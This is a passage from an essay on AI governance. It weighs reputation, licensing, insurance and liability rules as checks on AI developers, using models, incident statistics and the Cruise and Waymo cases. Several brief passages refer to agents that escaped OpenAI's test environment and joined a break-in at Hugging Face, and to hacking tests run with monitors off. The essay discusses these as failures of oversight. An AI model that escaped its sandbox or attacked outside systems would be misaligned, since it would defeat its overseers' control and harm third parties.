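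The earliest outside pressure came from OpenAI's peers and the press. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details of what the agents had done, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. A spokesperson promised a public technical report, though OpenAI had already said it would share more once it finished investigating. OpenAI published the report about a month later, and much of what outsiders know about the decisions of May, June and July comes from it.

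## Whether reputation and licensing discipline developers

The journalists and rival executives who pressed OpenAI for details in July couldn't fine the company, but they could damage its reputation. A bad reputation or the loss of a licence can hurt a developer without any court being involved, so either might discipline a company that has little to fear from lawsuits.

### What customers would have to know

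Uber shows how reputation can work. Schneier (2023) writes in *AI and Trust* that driving a taxi used to be one of America's most dangerous jobs, and that Uber changed this by tracking drivers and passengers and letting them rate each other. Anyone deciding whether to share a car with a driver or passenger can see that person's rating. Reputation can discipline AI developers in the same way only if customers learn when a system fails, know who developed it, and have an alternative.

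Companies rarely disclose their AI failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half the cases, they didn't mention even the general type of risk, before or after the incident. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but its parent company's filings mentioned no risk of that type.

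These filings exist to inform investors, so a company may legally leave out a harm that costs it nothing. Many AI companies don't have to file. OpenAI, which wasn't in the sample, was linked to more incidents than every sampled company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The public mostly hears about incidents from the press, which misses some.

It can also be hard to know whose system failed. If a hospital's triage software wrongly sends a patient home, the patient will blame the hospital and may never find out which company's model the software uses. The hospital knows which company it is and can cancel the contract. Reputation probably disciplines developers better when they sell to businesses, provided the businesses notice the failures.

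Individual users can switch chatbots easily. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Gemini app's market share had grown from 14.7% to 25.2% in about a year. The ability to switch doesn't help people who never chose the system that affects them, such as a job applicant whose application a model screens. Schneier notes that people sometimes have to entrust themselves to a powerful company because they have no real alternative.

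### Users who check

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to study when developers make safe systems. In the model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system (which the paper calls trusting it), developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. Members of each group tend to copy those who are doing better, so profitable behaviour spreads.

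The table uses values from their simulations to show what each party gets when users adopt the system. The letter *ε* stands for the fraction of the benefit that users still get from an unsafe system. It is negative if the system does them more harm than good.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
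| Unsafe | Enforces | 4*ε* | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4*ε* | 4 | 4 |

Safety costs the developer 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules imposes a penalty of 1.5 for unsafe development, so the developer should choose safety if it expects enforcement. But regulators always do better by not enforcing, so they stop, and developers then stop paying for safety. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because regulators still wouldn't impose it. Users adopt the unsafe systems anyway if *ε* is positive and avoid them if it is negative.

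Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers has a limited effect, because once developers behave safely, regulators have nobody left to catch. Enforcement then lapses and unsafe systems return.

The best results come when users can see which regulators do their job and refuse to adopt systems overseen by the others. In the model, regulators receive funding only when users adopt, so a lax regulator now gets nothing and a diligent one gets 3.5. If a share *x* of users are willing to adopt on these terms and a share *z* of regulators enforce, safety pays for the developer when

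1.5 × *x* × *z* > 0.5,

or when *xz* is above one third. This works only if enforcement is cheap. When Alalawi and colleagues raised its cost from 0.5 to 5, a diligent regulator lost money even if everyone adopted, and discerning users were no longer enough to secure safe development. They think high costs are plausible for the most advanced models, because evaluators need expensive computing and compete with developers for expert staff.

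Only the regulator's reputation matters in this model, because users don't know how any particular developer has behaved and can't choose between developers. The model therefore supports publishing evidence about how well regulators work, but it doesn't show that developers' reputations will keep them careful. Its assumption that regulators' funding depends on people buying the products they oversee is also questionable, since many agencies get their budgets from a legislature regardless of sales.

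*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, lets users watch the developer over repeated use and defines trust as checking less often. Suppose a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its system, safety costs it 0.5 each time, and a customer might use the system ten times. If customers check every time and leave if they find the system unsafe, a safe developer averages 3.5 per use. An unsafe one earns 4 only once, an average of 0.4 over the ten possible uses, so reputation would be enough here without any fine.

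But checking takes users time or money. While developers behave well, users who don't check do slightly better than those who do, so checking dies out. Developers then gain by cutting corners unless the fine is larger than the cost of safety. Bashir and colleagues found that systems became both safe and widely used when fines exceeded that cost and users still had the means to check occasionally. Neither model has been tested against data on real AI users, but the second reveals a real weakness of reputation. A good record makes people stop checking, which makes it easier for the developer to become careless.

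### Promises, grades and lost customers

If reputation disciplines developers, they should at least keep their public promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 indicators of whether they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

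These scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it kept the details secret. Secrecy may be sensible, but customers can't reward good practices they can't see. Apple had signed the commitments only in July 2024. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies. Publicity may have made them more careful about their promises, or the promises may have suited their business better.

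For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic did best with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some of the companies now make pausing depend on what their competitors do. They may reasonably fear that customers would punish them more for falling behind than for breaking a promise.

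The institute campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers build their own safety controls.

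The index also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Axios reported the grades on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The reviewers had stopped collecting evidence in early June, and they advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. But a customer who relied on OpenAI's relatively good grade would have had no warning of the break-in.

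Customers can react quickly when they do hear about something they dislike. In February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude took first place in US downloads.

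The effect was smaller than the headlines suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. People were also reacting to a business decision, which they could judge from a headline much more easily than they could judge whether a company has enough monitors on its internal tests.

There is little sign that bad safety grades drive users away. The market share of xAI's chatbot, Grok, rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year before Fortune's report, although the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D in its winter 2025 safety index. Some of the new users may never have heard of the grade, and others may have preferred a chatbot with fewer restrictions.

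Investors might be more alert. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) estimates that AI incidents at five American financial companies cost shareholders an average of 21% in the short term. Five companies are too few to generalise from, and they weren't AI developers. Studies of cyberattacks cover far more cases, but their results conflict on whether share prices reliably fall. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a company as large as Alphabet may be too small to matter to investors.

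Reputation seems to discipline companies better when someone makes their failures public. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. AI companies also narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those gaps. In both cases, outsiders could see evidence about safety itself rather than guess from what the company stood to lose.

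### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer that reports its own failures may lose customers to competitors that hide theirs. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) call this a collective action problem, since everyone could learn from shared incident reports but each company would rather not go first. They suggest letting developers report anonymously to a trusted third party. Anonymous reports would help engineers learn from the failures, but customers still wouldn't know which developer to avoid.

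Liability gives developers another reason to keep quiet about risks. If frank warnings become evidence in court, as VandeHei and Allen expect, stronger liability could make reputation a weaker check by depriving customers of the information they need to judge developers.

VandeHei and Allen also say that AI companies are likely to argue in their defence that they warned people often and worked hard to reduce the danger. A jury may well find this persuasive if the company acted on its own warnings. Investors may also be more forgiving of companies that disclose risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk.

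Companies can try to get these benefits by disclosing risks in vague terms. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 845 incidents where the company's filings covered that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of cases, the company left the passage on that risk unchanged, and in another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already led to an incident. Customers learn very little from a warning like that, though it may help the company in court.

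Employees can sometimes tell outsiders what the company won't. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

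The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that handles dangerous capabilities has good reason to enforce confidentiality, and people who work on safety still have to follow the rules. But outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. If OpenAI's remaining staff believe a misjudged message to METR could get them fired, they will probably say less, even if OpenAI never intended that.

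### Permission to drive in California

A company that loses its licence loses future business, which may be worth far more than the money it has now. Even if this threat doesn't make the company careful, withdrawing the licence stops the activity. Licensing can therefore protect people from a developer that couldn't pay damages, and a regulator can act before anyone gets hurt.

California's regulation of driverless cars is a useful test. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers in them. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city.

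On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars weren't safe for the public and that it had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed its officials on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but hadn't pointed out the dragging.

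Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. State and federal authorities eventually fined it about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension may not have been decisive. Still, losing the right to operate threatened Cruise more than the fines did.

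The DMV acted within about three weeks, whereas a lawsuit could have taken years. But a Cruise car operating with official permission had already seriously injured someone.

California acted earlier with Waymo, barring its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's statement that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. If so, nobody had an injury to sue over. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, including where California has no authority.

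The state let Waymo continue on city streets, which was probably wise. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is right, banning the cars altogether could cause injuries, because human drivers would replace them. But the average is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway. The state could restrict the cars where they had performed badly without waiting for Waymo to fix the problem.

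### An order is not a licence

The US government has also restricted AI models, though without a licensing system. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department intervened on national security grounds under export-control law. The Future of Life Institute describes this as an order to suspend Fable 5. DeBardeleben explains that the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and that Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restriction. Fable 5 returned worldwide, and Mythos 5 returned first to approved American organisations.

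The June order shows how quickly a government can withdraw an AI model from use. The government didn't have to prove that the model had injured anyone, and Anthropic's wealth made no difference. Under a licensing system, Anthropic would have applied for permission before the release and known what standard it had to meet. The government would have examined the model against that standard and could have attached conditions. The June order instead came after the release and restricted people by nationality. It addressed the danger of foreigners using the models for hacking, but it didn't establish that the models were safe for the Americans who could still use them.

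The government handled OpenAI's next release somewhat more like a licence application. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, so the assessment at least came before the general release, although the company was responding to a request rather than applying for a permit.

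### Capture and dependence

Scott Bessent's worry that the largest labs could capture a regulator is serious. If approval cost $5 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, but a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company would also have more experts to send to meetings about the standards and more jobs to offer retiring officials. A regulator could reduce the problem by exempting less dangerous systems and charging small companies less, but large companies would still have more influence over which systems and companies qualified.

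Officials might also use their power for reasons other than safety. In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping safeguards the company considered important. The power to withdraw Anthropic's licence would have given the government a stronger threat. The June order doesn't look like retaliation, since the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI. But a licensing law should still specify the grounds for refusal and let companies appeal to a court.

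A harder problem is that regulators depend on developers for information. The DMV learned what Cruise had left out because another agency knew about it. With an AI agent, the relevant records may exist only on the developer's servers, and there may have been no witnesses. A regulator that sees only what the developer chooses to submit could accept a well-written report without learning that the system is dangerous.

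Licensing gives developers a reason to be more open. A company's candour can help the other side in a lawsuit, but a company that hides safety information from a licensing authority risks losing its permission to operate, as Cruise did. This works only if the authority has some chance of discovering the omission, so it needs to be able to run its own tests, inspect original logs and speak to employees without the company punishing them. Companies' reports to the authority may also need some protection from use in lawsuits, or company lawyers will still advise saying as little as possible.

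A licence could depend only on what the developer stands to lose. California requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, and Cruise did so. This helps victims get compensation, but nobody could have learned from it that a Cruise car might drag a person while pulling over. The DMV acted on evidence of what the car had done when it suspended Cruise's permits. Passengers who rely on a permit therefore rely on someone else's examination of the car, as well as on the company's fear of losing the permit.

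An AI licence would need similar evidence about the system, and the regulator would have to re-examine the system after major changes or when the developer gave it new powers. The licence would also have to cover more than public releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the day after agents escaped from the company's test environment, and the GPT-5.6 Sol model took part in the break-in that followed. An inspector who examined only the customer version could have approved it without checking whether anyone was monitoring the tests.

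## Developers who cannot pay for the harm

California makes driverless-car companies show that they can pay $5 million, which is enough for most crashes. Some AI systems could do far more damage than their developers could pay for. Lawyers call a party in that position *judgment-proof*, even if it could pay part of what it owes. Its victims do not receive full compensation, and it has less reason to be careful.

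### How a shortage of assets reduces care

A company with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to safety. The developer's costs take the same form as in his comparison of liability with regulation, where *H* was the harm and *A* the most that the developer could pay. Now write *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the resulting chance of harm and *q* for the chance of being held liable. Under strict liability, the developer minimises

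*x* + *q* × *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*),

whereas society wants *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H* to be as low as possible.

Suppose a system could cause $1 trillion of harm, so *H* is 1,000 in billions of dollars, and victims always win their case, so *q* is 1. Suppose also that *p*(*x*) = 0.01·e^(−*x*), so the risk is 1% if the developer spends nothing and halves with every $0.7 billion it spends. A developer with less than $1 trillion then does best by spending ln(0.01 × *A*) billion dollars, or nothing if that number is negative.

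| Developer's assets | Spending on care, strict liability | Remaining risk | Spending on care, negligence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn or more | $2.30bn | 0.1% | $2.30bn | 0.1% |
| $400bn | $1.39bn | 0.25% | $2.30bn | 0.1% |
| $200bn | $0.69bn | 0.5% | $0.69bn | 0.5% |
| $50bn | $0 | 1% | $0 | 1% |

The top row shows the best outcome for society. The developer with $50 billion spends nothing because the first dollar spent on safety would save it only 50 cents in expected damages. In this example, liability gives developers with less than $100 billion no reason to spend money on safety.

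When *A* is less than *H*, a developer that is hard to sue behaves like one with less money, because only the product of *q* and *A* matters. For example, a developer with $400 billion that escapes liability half the time behaves like one with $200 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, still want to keep the two problems separate. The distinction matters in practice because larger awards can make up for harm that is never traced to the developer, but not for the developer's lack of money.

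The negligence columns follow from another of Shavell's results. Under strict liability, the developer with $400 billion spends $1.39 billion on care and expects to pay another $1 billion in damages. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if it spent $2.30 billion on full care, which is slightly cheaper, so it takes full care. This holds for developers with assets down to about $368 billion. Below that, it's cheaper to be careless and risk bankruptcy. The advantage of negligence also depends on courts knowing what full care would have been, which they find hard to establish for software.

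A shortage of assets also affects whether the developer releases the system. The developer with $50 billion expects to lose only $0.5 billion from an accident, so it will release any system that earns more than that, even though the expected harm is $10 billion. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

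Real developers with little money do spend something on safety, because their customers and many of their engineers want it. The model shows only how much liability adds to those motives. Its numbers are invented, since nobody knows *p*(*x*) for an actual AI system.

### What a court could collect from Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026, gives an unusually clear picture of how much a leading developer could pay. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and that investors expected the listing to raise about another $100 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money on hand at $131 billion.

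Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash would roughly pay for the damage from Katrina, but for less than 1% of the cost of the pandemic. In the example above, a developer with $122 billion would spend $0.2 billion on care and leave a risk of 0.82%, about eight times the best level.

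However, investors expected Anthropic to be worth between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion once listed, and its shareholders could lose all of that in a disaster, even if victims could collect little compensation. If managers care about the share price, the right value of *A* for deterrence may be closer to $2 trillion than to $122 billion, in which case the company in the example would take full care.

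The reply is weaker than it looks, though, because most of a valuation like that depends on expected future profits and can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. A company whose AI business is already failing might risk a dangerous release to save itself, since its shareholders would have little left to lose. A high valuation also doesn't give a company the cash to compensate victims. Anthropic could try to raise cash by selling new shares, but few people would want to buy shares in a company that had just caused a trillion-dollar disaster.

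Victims would also have to share the cash with other creditors. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel, so it owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with security over particular assets are paid first from those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy and some favoured claims, such as certain wages and taxes, come next. People the company has injured usually share what's left with its other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed.

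Suppose $200 billion were left after a disaster, with victims owed $1 trillion and computing suppliers owed $441 billion. If neither group had security, the victims would get about $139 billion, or 14 cents on the dollar. If the suppliers had security over the whole $200 billion, the victims would get nothing. The suppliers' real claims would probably be smaller, because they could rent the computers to somebody else. But other creditors might also compete with the victims for the money. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

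A company can deliberately leave less money for the people it harms by borrowing against its assets, because secured lenders are paid before victims. A legislature could require that victims be paid first. Lenders would then have a reason to check how safe a developer was before lending to it. They would also charge more, even to developers that were already careful.

### Oil wells and factories

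The theory predicts that companies behave worse when they can't be made to pay for the harm they cause. Two studies of older industries show that they do, though neither is about rare catastrophes.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower used state records to study what changed when Texas began requiring oil and gas operators to post a bond. Operators are supposed to plug wells that run dry, since an open well can contaminate groundwater. Before the requirement, a small operator could instead go bankrupt and leave its wells to the state. Operators usually bought the bond from a private company, which guaranteed the clean-up.

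About 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, which suggests that some of their drilling had been profitable only because they could avoid paying for the damage. Environmental outcomes, including those for groundwater, improved sharply.

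This is the best evidence that making companies able to pay can change what they do, but it may not carry over well to AI. Abandoned wells are common, the cost of plugging one is fairly predictable, and an inspector can see whether the operator has done it. A company selling bonds can therefore tell good customers from bad ones. Part of the improvement came from driving out the poorest firms, which in Texas were often the worst, whereas the companies training the most powerful AI models are among the richest.

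*The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, examines a change in the opposite direction. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder, in some parts of the United States, to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Courts elsewhere in the country already protected parents to a similar degree. Akey and Appel compared how subsidiaries' toxic emissions changed in the two areas and found that the extra protection raised them by 5% to 9%. The companies apparently invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and production doesn't seem to explain the increase.

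An effect of that size shows that most pollution control didn't depend on the parent's liability. Still, the companies economised on prevention, the spending that matters most for AI safety. The study also suggests letting victims claim against the parent when an AI laboratory belongs to a bigger company. Shavell thinks extending liability this way works to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. Alphabet can control Google DeepMind, but a passive investor with 1% of a start-up has little control, and making it liable would mostly discourage investment.

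### Compulsory insurance

An insurer could pay for harm that a developer can't afford to cover. Developers have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves. For a company with $30,000 that buys $100,000 of cover, that share is seven-tenths. A law could require developers to buy the insurance.

The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's precautions. Suppose the law requires the developer in the earlier example to insure the full $1 trillion. If the insurer can observe the precautions and charge accordingly, the fair premium is $1,000 × *p*(*x*) billion. The developer then faces the same total costs as society, so it spends $2.30 billion on care and pays a premium of $1 billion. Even the developer with $50 billion would do this if it could afford to.

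If the insurer can't observe the precautions, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the insurance pays for any accident. So the developer spends nothing on care, the risk stays at 1%, and the fair premium is $10 billion. For the developer with $400 billion, that is much worse than having no insurance, because without it the developer would have reduced the risk to 0.25%.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares required insurance with a simpler rule that only parties with enough assets may carry on an activity. When insurers can observe how careful the insured party is, the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement. When they can't, the asset requirement may be better because it leaves the party's own money at stake. But an asset requirement also keeps out companies with too few assets, even if their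 products would do more good than harm. Applied to AI, it would reserve the most dangerous work for the richest companies, and Scott Bessent already worries that those companies will use regulation against smaller rivals.

Compulsory insurance is therefore another way to require evidence about AI systems, which the insurer collects. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers do this well and whether insurance reduces harm overall, after allowing for *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though he says it didn't fund the research.

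Insurers have a mixed record on safety. Some have audited their clients, enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only superficially and to hide information that might help someone sue them. Trout expects insurers to improve safety least where a product hurts its own buyers, because buyers already put pressure on the seller. He expects them to improve it most for catastrophes that hit outsiders, where that pressure is weak and managers are most likely to be overconfident.

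He sees a lot of potential in frontier AI (the most capable models) but doubts that the market will realise it without help. He would like the law to encourage a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks ordinary policies leave out. Ideally, this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would forbid "pure captives", insurers owned entirely by the company they insure.

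A single insurer makes sense if competing insurers would undercut one another's safety requirements. A mutual also gives each developer a reason to care whether the others are reckless. But a mutual with five members can't spread a trillion-dollar loss the way a car insurer spreads the cost of crashes over millions of drivers. Unless it finds outside investors, it can pay out only what its members can put in. It might make developers more careful but still leave victims with most of their losses.

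Commercial insurers have meanwhile been moving to limit their cover for harm from AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. These exclusions may be temporary, since insurers have often excluded a new risk and later sold separate cover for it, as they did with cyberattacks.

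Anthropic warns in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports a similar warning about the company's current policies. Sellers adds that insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A prospectus lists every risk the lawyers can identify, so these warnings aren't forecasts. But a lack of expertise is a more serious problem than a lack of capacity, because an insurer that doesn't understand the risk can't reward a developer for reducing it.

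### What nuclear power did

Private insurers once hesitated to cover nuclear power too. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has amended and extended several times. The owner of a large American reactor site must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other large reactors also contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the insurance and these contributions, about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything more.

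In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes something similar for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, would have to insure that liability, and would be the only party that victims could sue. Victims would then avoid a long argument about whether the developer, the deployer or a supplier was to blame, which is an advantage when several companies have worked on the same system. Trout would apply the rule to near misses as well as disasters. He presents insurance as an aid to regulation, not a replacement for it.

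An accident can cost far more than the American scheme's $16 billion cap. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or roughly twelve times the cap. The law makes reactor owners judgment-proof above the cap, even if they have the money to pay. Under the same cap, the AI developer in the example would spend nothing on care. No accident has ever tested the scheme's second layer either. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, came to about $71 million.

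So liability can't be the main reason American reactors are run carefully. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. They had good reason to, since another accident at the worst-run plant could have turned the public against all of them. The nuclear case supports compulsory insurance as one part of a system in which outsiders examine the plants, but hardly supports using insurance instead of that examination.

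AI would also be harder to insure than reactors. A meltdown does most of its damage in one region, and engineers have spent decades estimating how reactors fail. One AI model may run in thousands of companies at once and make the same mistake in all of them. Dean Ball's complaint that nobody has a good quantitative model of catastrophic AI risk applies to nuclear-style insurance as much as to any other kind.

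### Making competitors and investors pay

Friedman, a law student who was a fellow at LawAI, proposes that if one frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, all the others would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it was. American states already do something like this with insurance companies, which must pay certain claims when a competitor fails.

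This could create moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its competitors will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others pay nothing until the guilty company has lost everything. He also considers having them pay sooner, because the failing company might own valuable safety research that a less scrupulous buyer could acquire. Those earlier payments could be loans.

The stricter threshold doesn't change the careless developer's own incentives. In the earlier example, the developer with $50 billion still loses $50 billion and spends nothing on care. But its competitors now bear the other $950 billion. If they could get it to spend $2.30 billion and cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, they would save $8.55 billion in expected payments, so together they have a strong reason to pay for its precautions or insist on them. Ten equal competitors would save only $0.86 billion each,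 less than the $2.30 billion cost, so none of them would pay for the precautions alone. Friedman therefore expects companies to make safety agreements with one another, and would write an antitrust exemption into the statute to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

The weak point is how to measure riskiness. Friedman suggests a formula based on things like computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, which measure a company's size. A developer that kept its monitors on during hacking tests would owe as much as an equally large one that switched them off. To reward the careful developer, the formula would need evidence about how each company's systems behave and how it runs them. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability would also do nothing where the law holds no one liable. And the industry's combined assets could fall far short of the cost of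 another pandemic, especially since a disaster caused by one AI company would probably drive down the share prices of the rest.

Outside investors could add money through *catastrophe bonds*, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up cash at the start and earn a high rate of interest. If the specified disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the cash, which goes towards paying for the harm. This solves the problem of collecting, because the money is already in an account when the disaster happens. Investors would also demand a higher rate from a developer they thought was reckless, so the public could use the rate to see how risky investors think a developer is.

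But the amount of bonds sold limits the incentive. Suppose an AI developer sold $10 billion of these bonds. Cutting the risk of disaster from 1% to 0.1% would reduce investors' expected losses by $90 million a year, and the developer might save about that much in interest. In the example, that reduction costs $2.30 billion. The whole catastrophe bond market is worth tens of billions of dollars, so bonds could hardly cover a $1 trillion risk. The contract would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely enough to prevent disputes over whether one had happened, which is much harder than specifying a hurricane's wind speed.

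### Charging for near misses

All these arrangements are meant to make more money available after a disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil instead proposes making developers pay earlier, when they cause a smaller harm that suggests a catastrophe was possible. The court would award the victim ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

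No developer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose a fault in a system has a 0.01% chance of causing one, and the developer could pay only $100 billion. Liability would normally leave the other $900 billion uncovered, which is an expected loss of $90 million. Suppose the same fault also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident first. If the court adds $90 million ÷ 0.05, or $1.8 billion, to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected payment rises by the missing $90 million. Most large developers could pay $1.8 billion.

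The Hugging Face break-in might call for such an award. Hugging Face's own losses seem to have been modest, but the agents that attacked it could plausibly have attacked a hospital or a bank. Under Weil's proposal, the court would ask what worse outcomes OpenAI had risked by running those tests. Even a victim with small losses might then find a lawsuit worthwhile.

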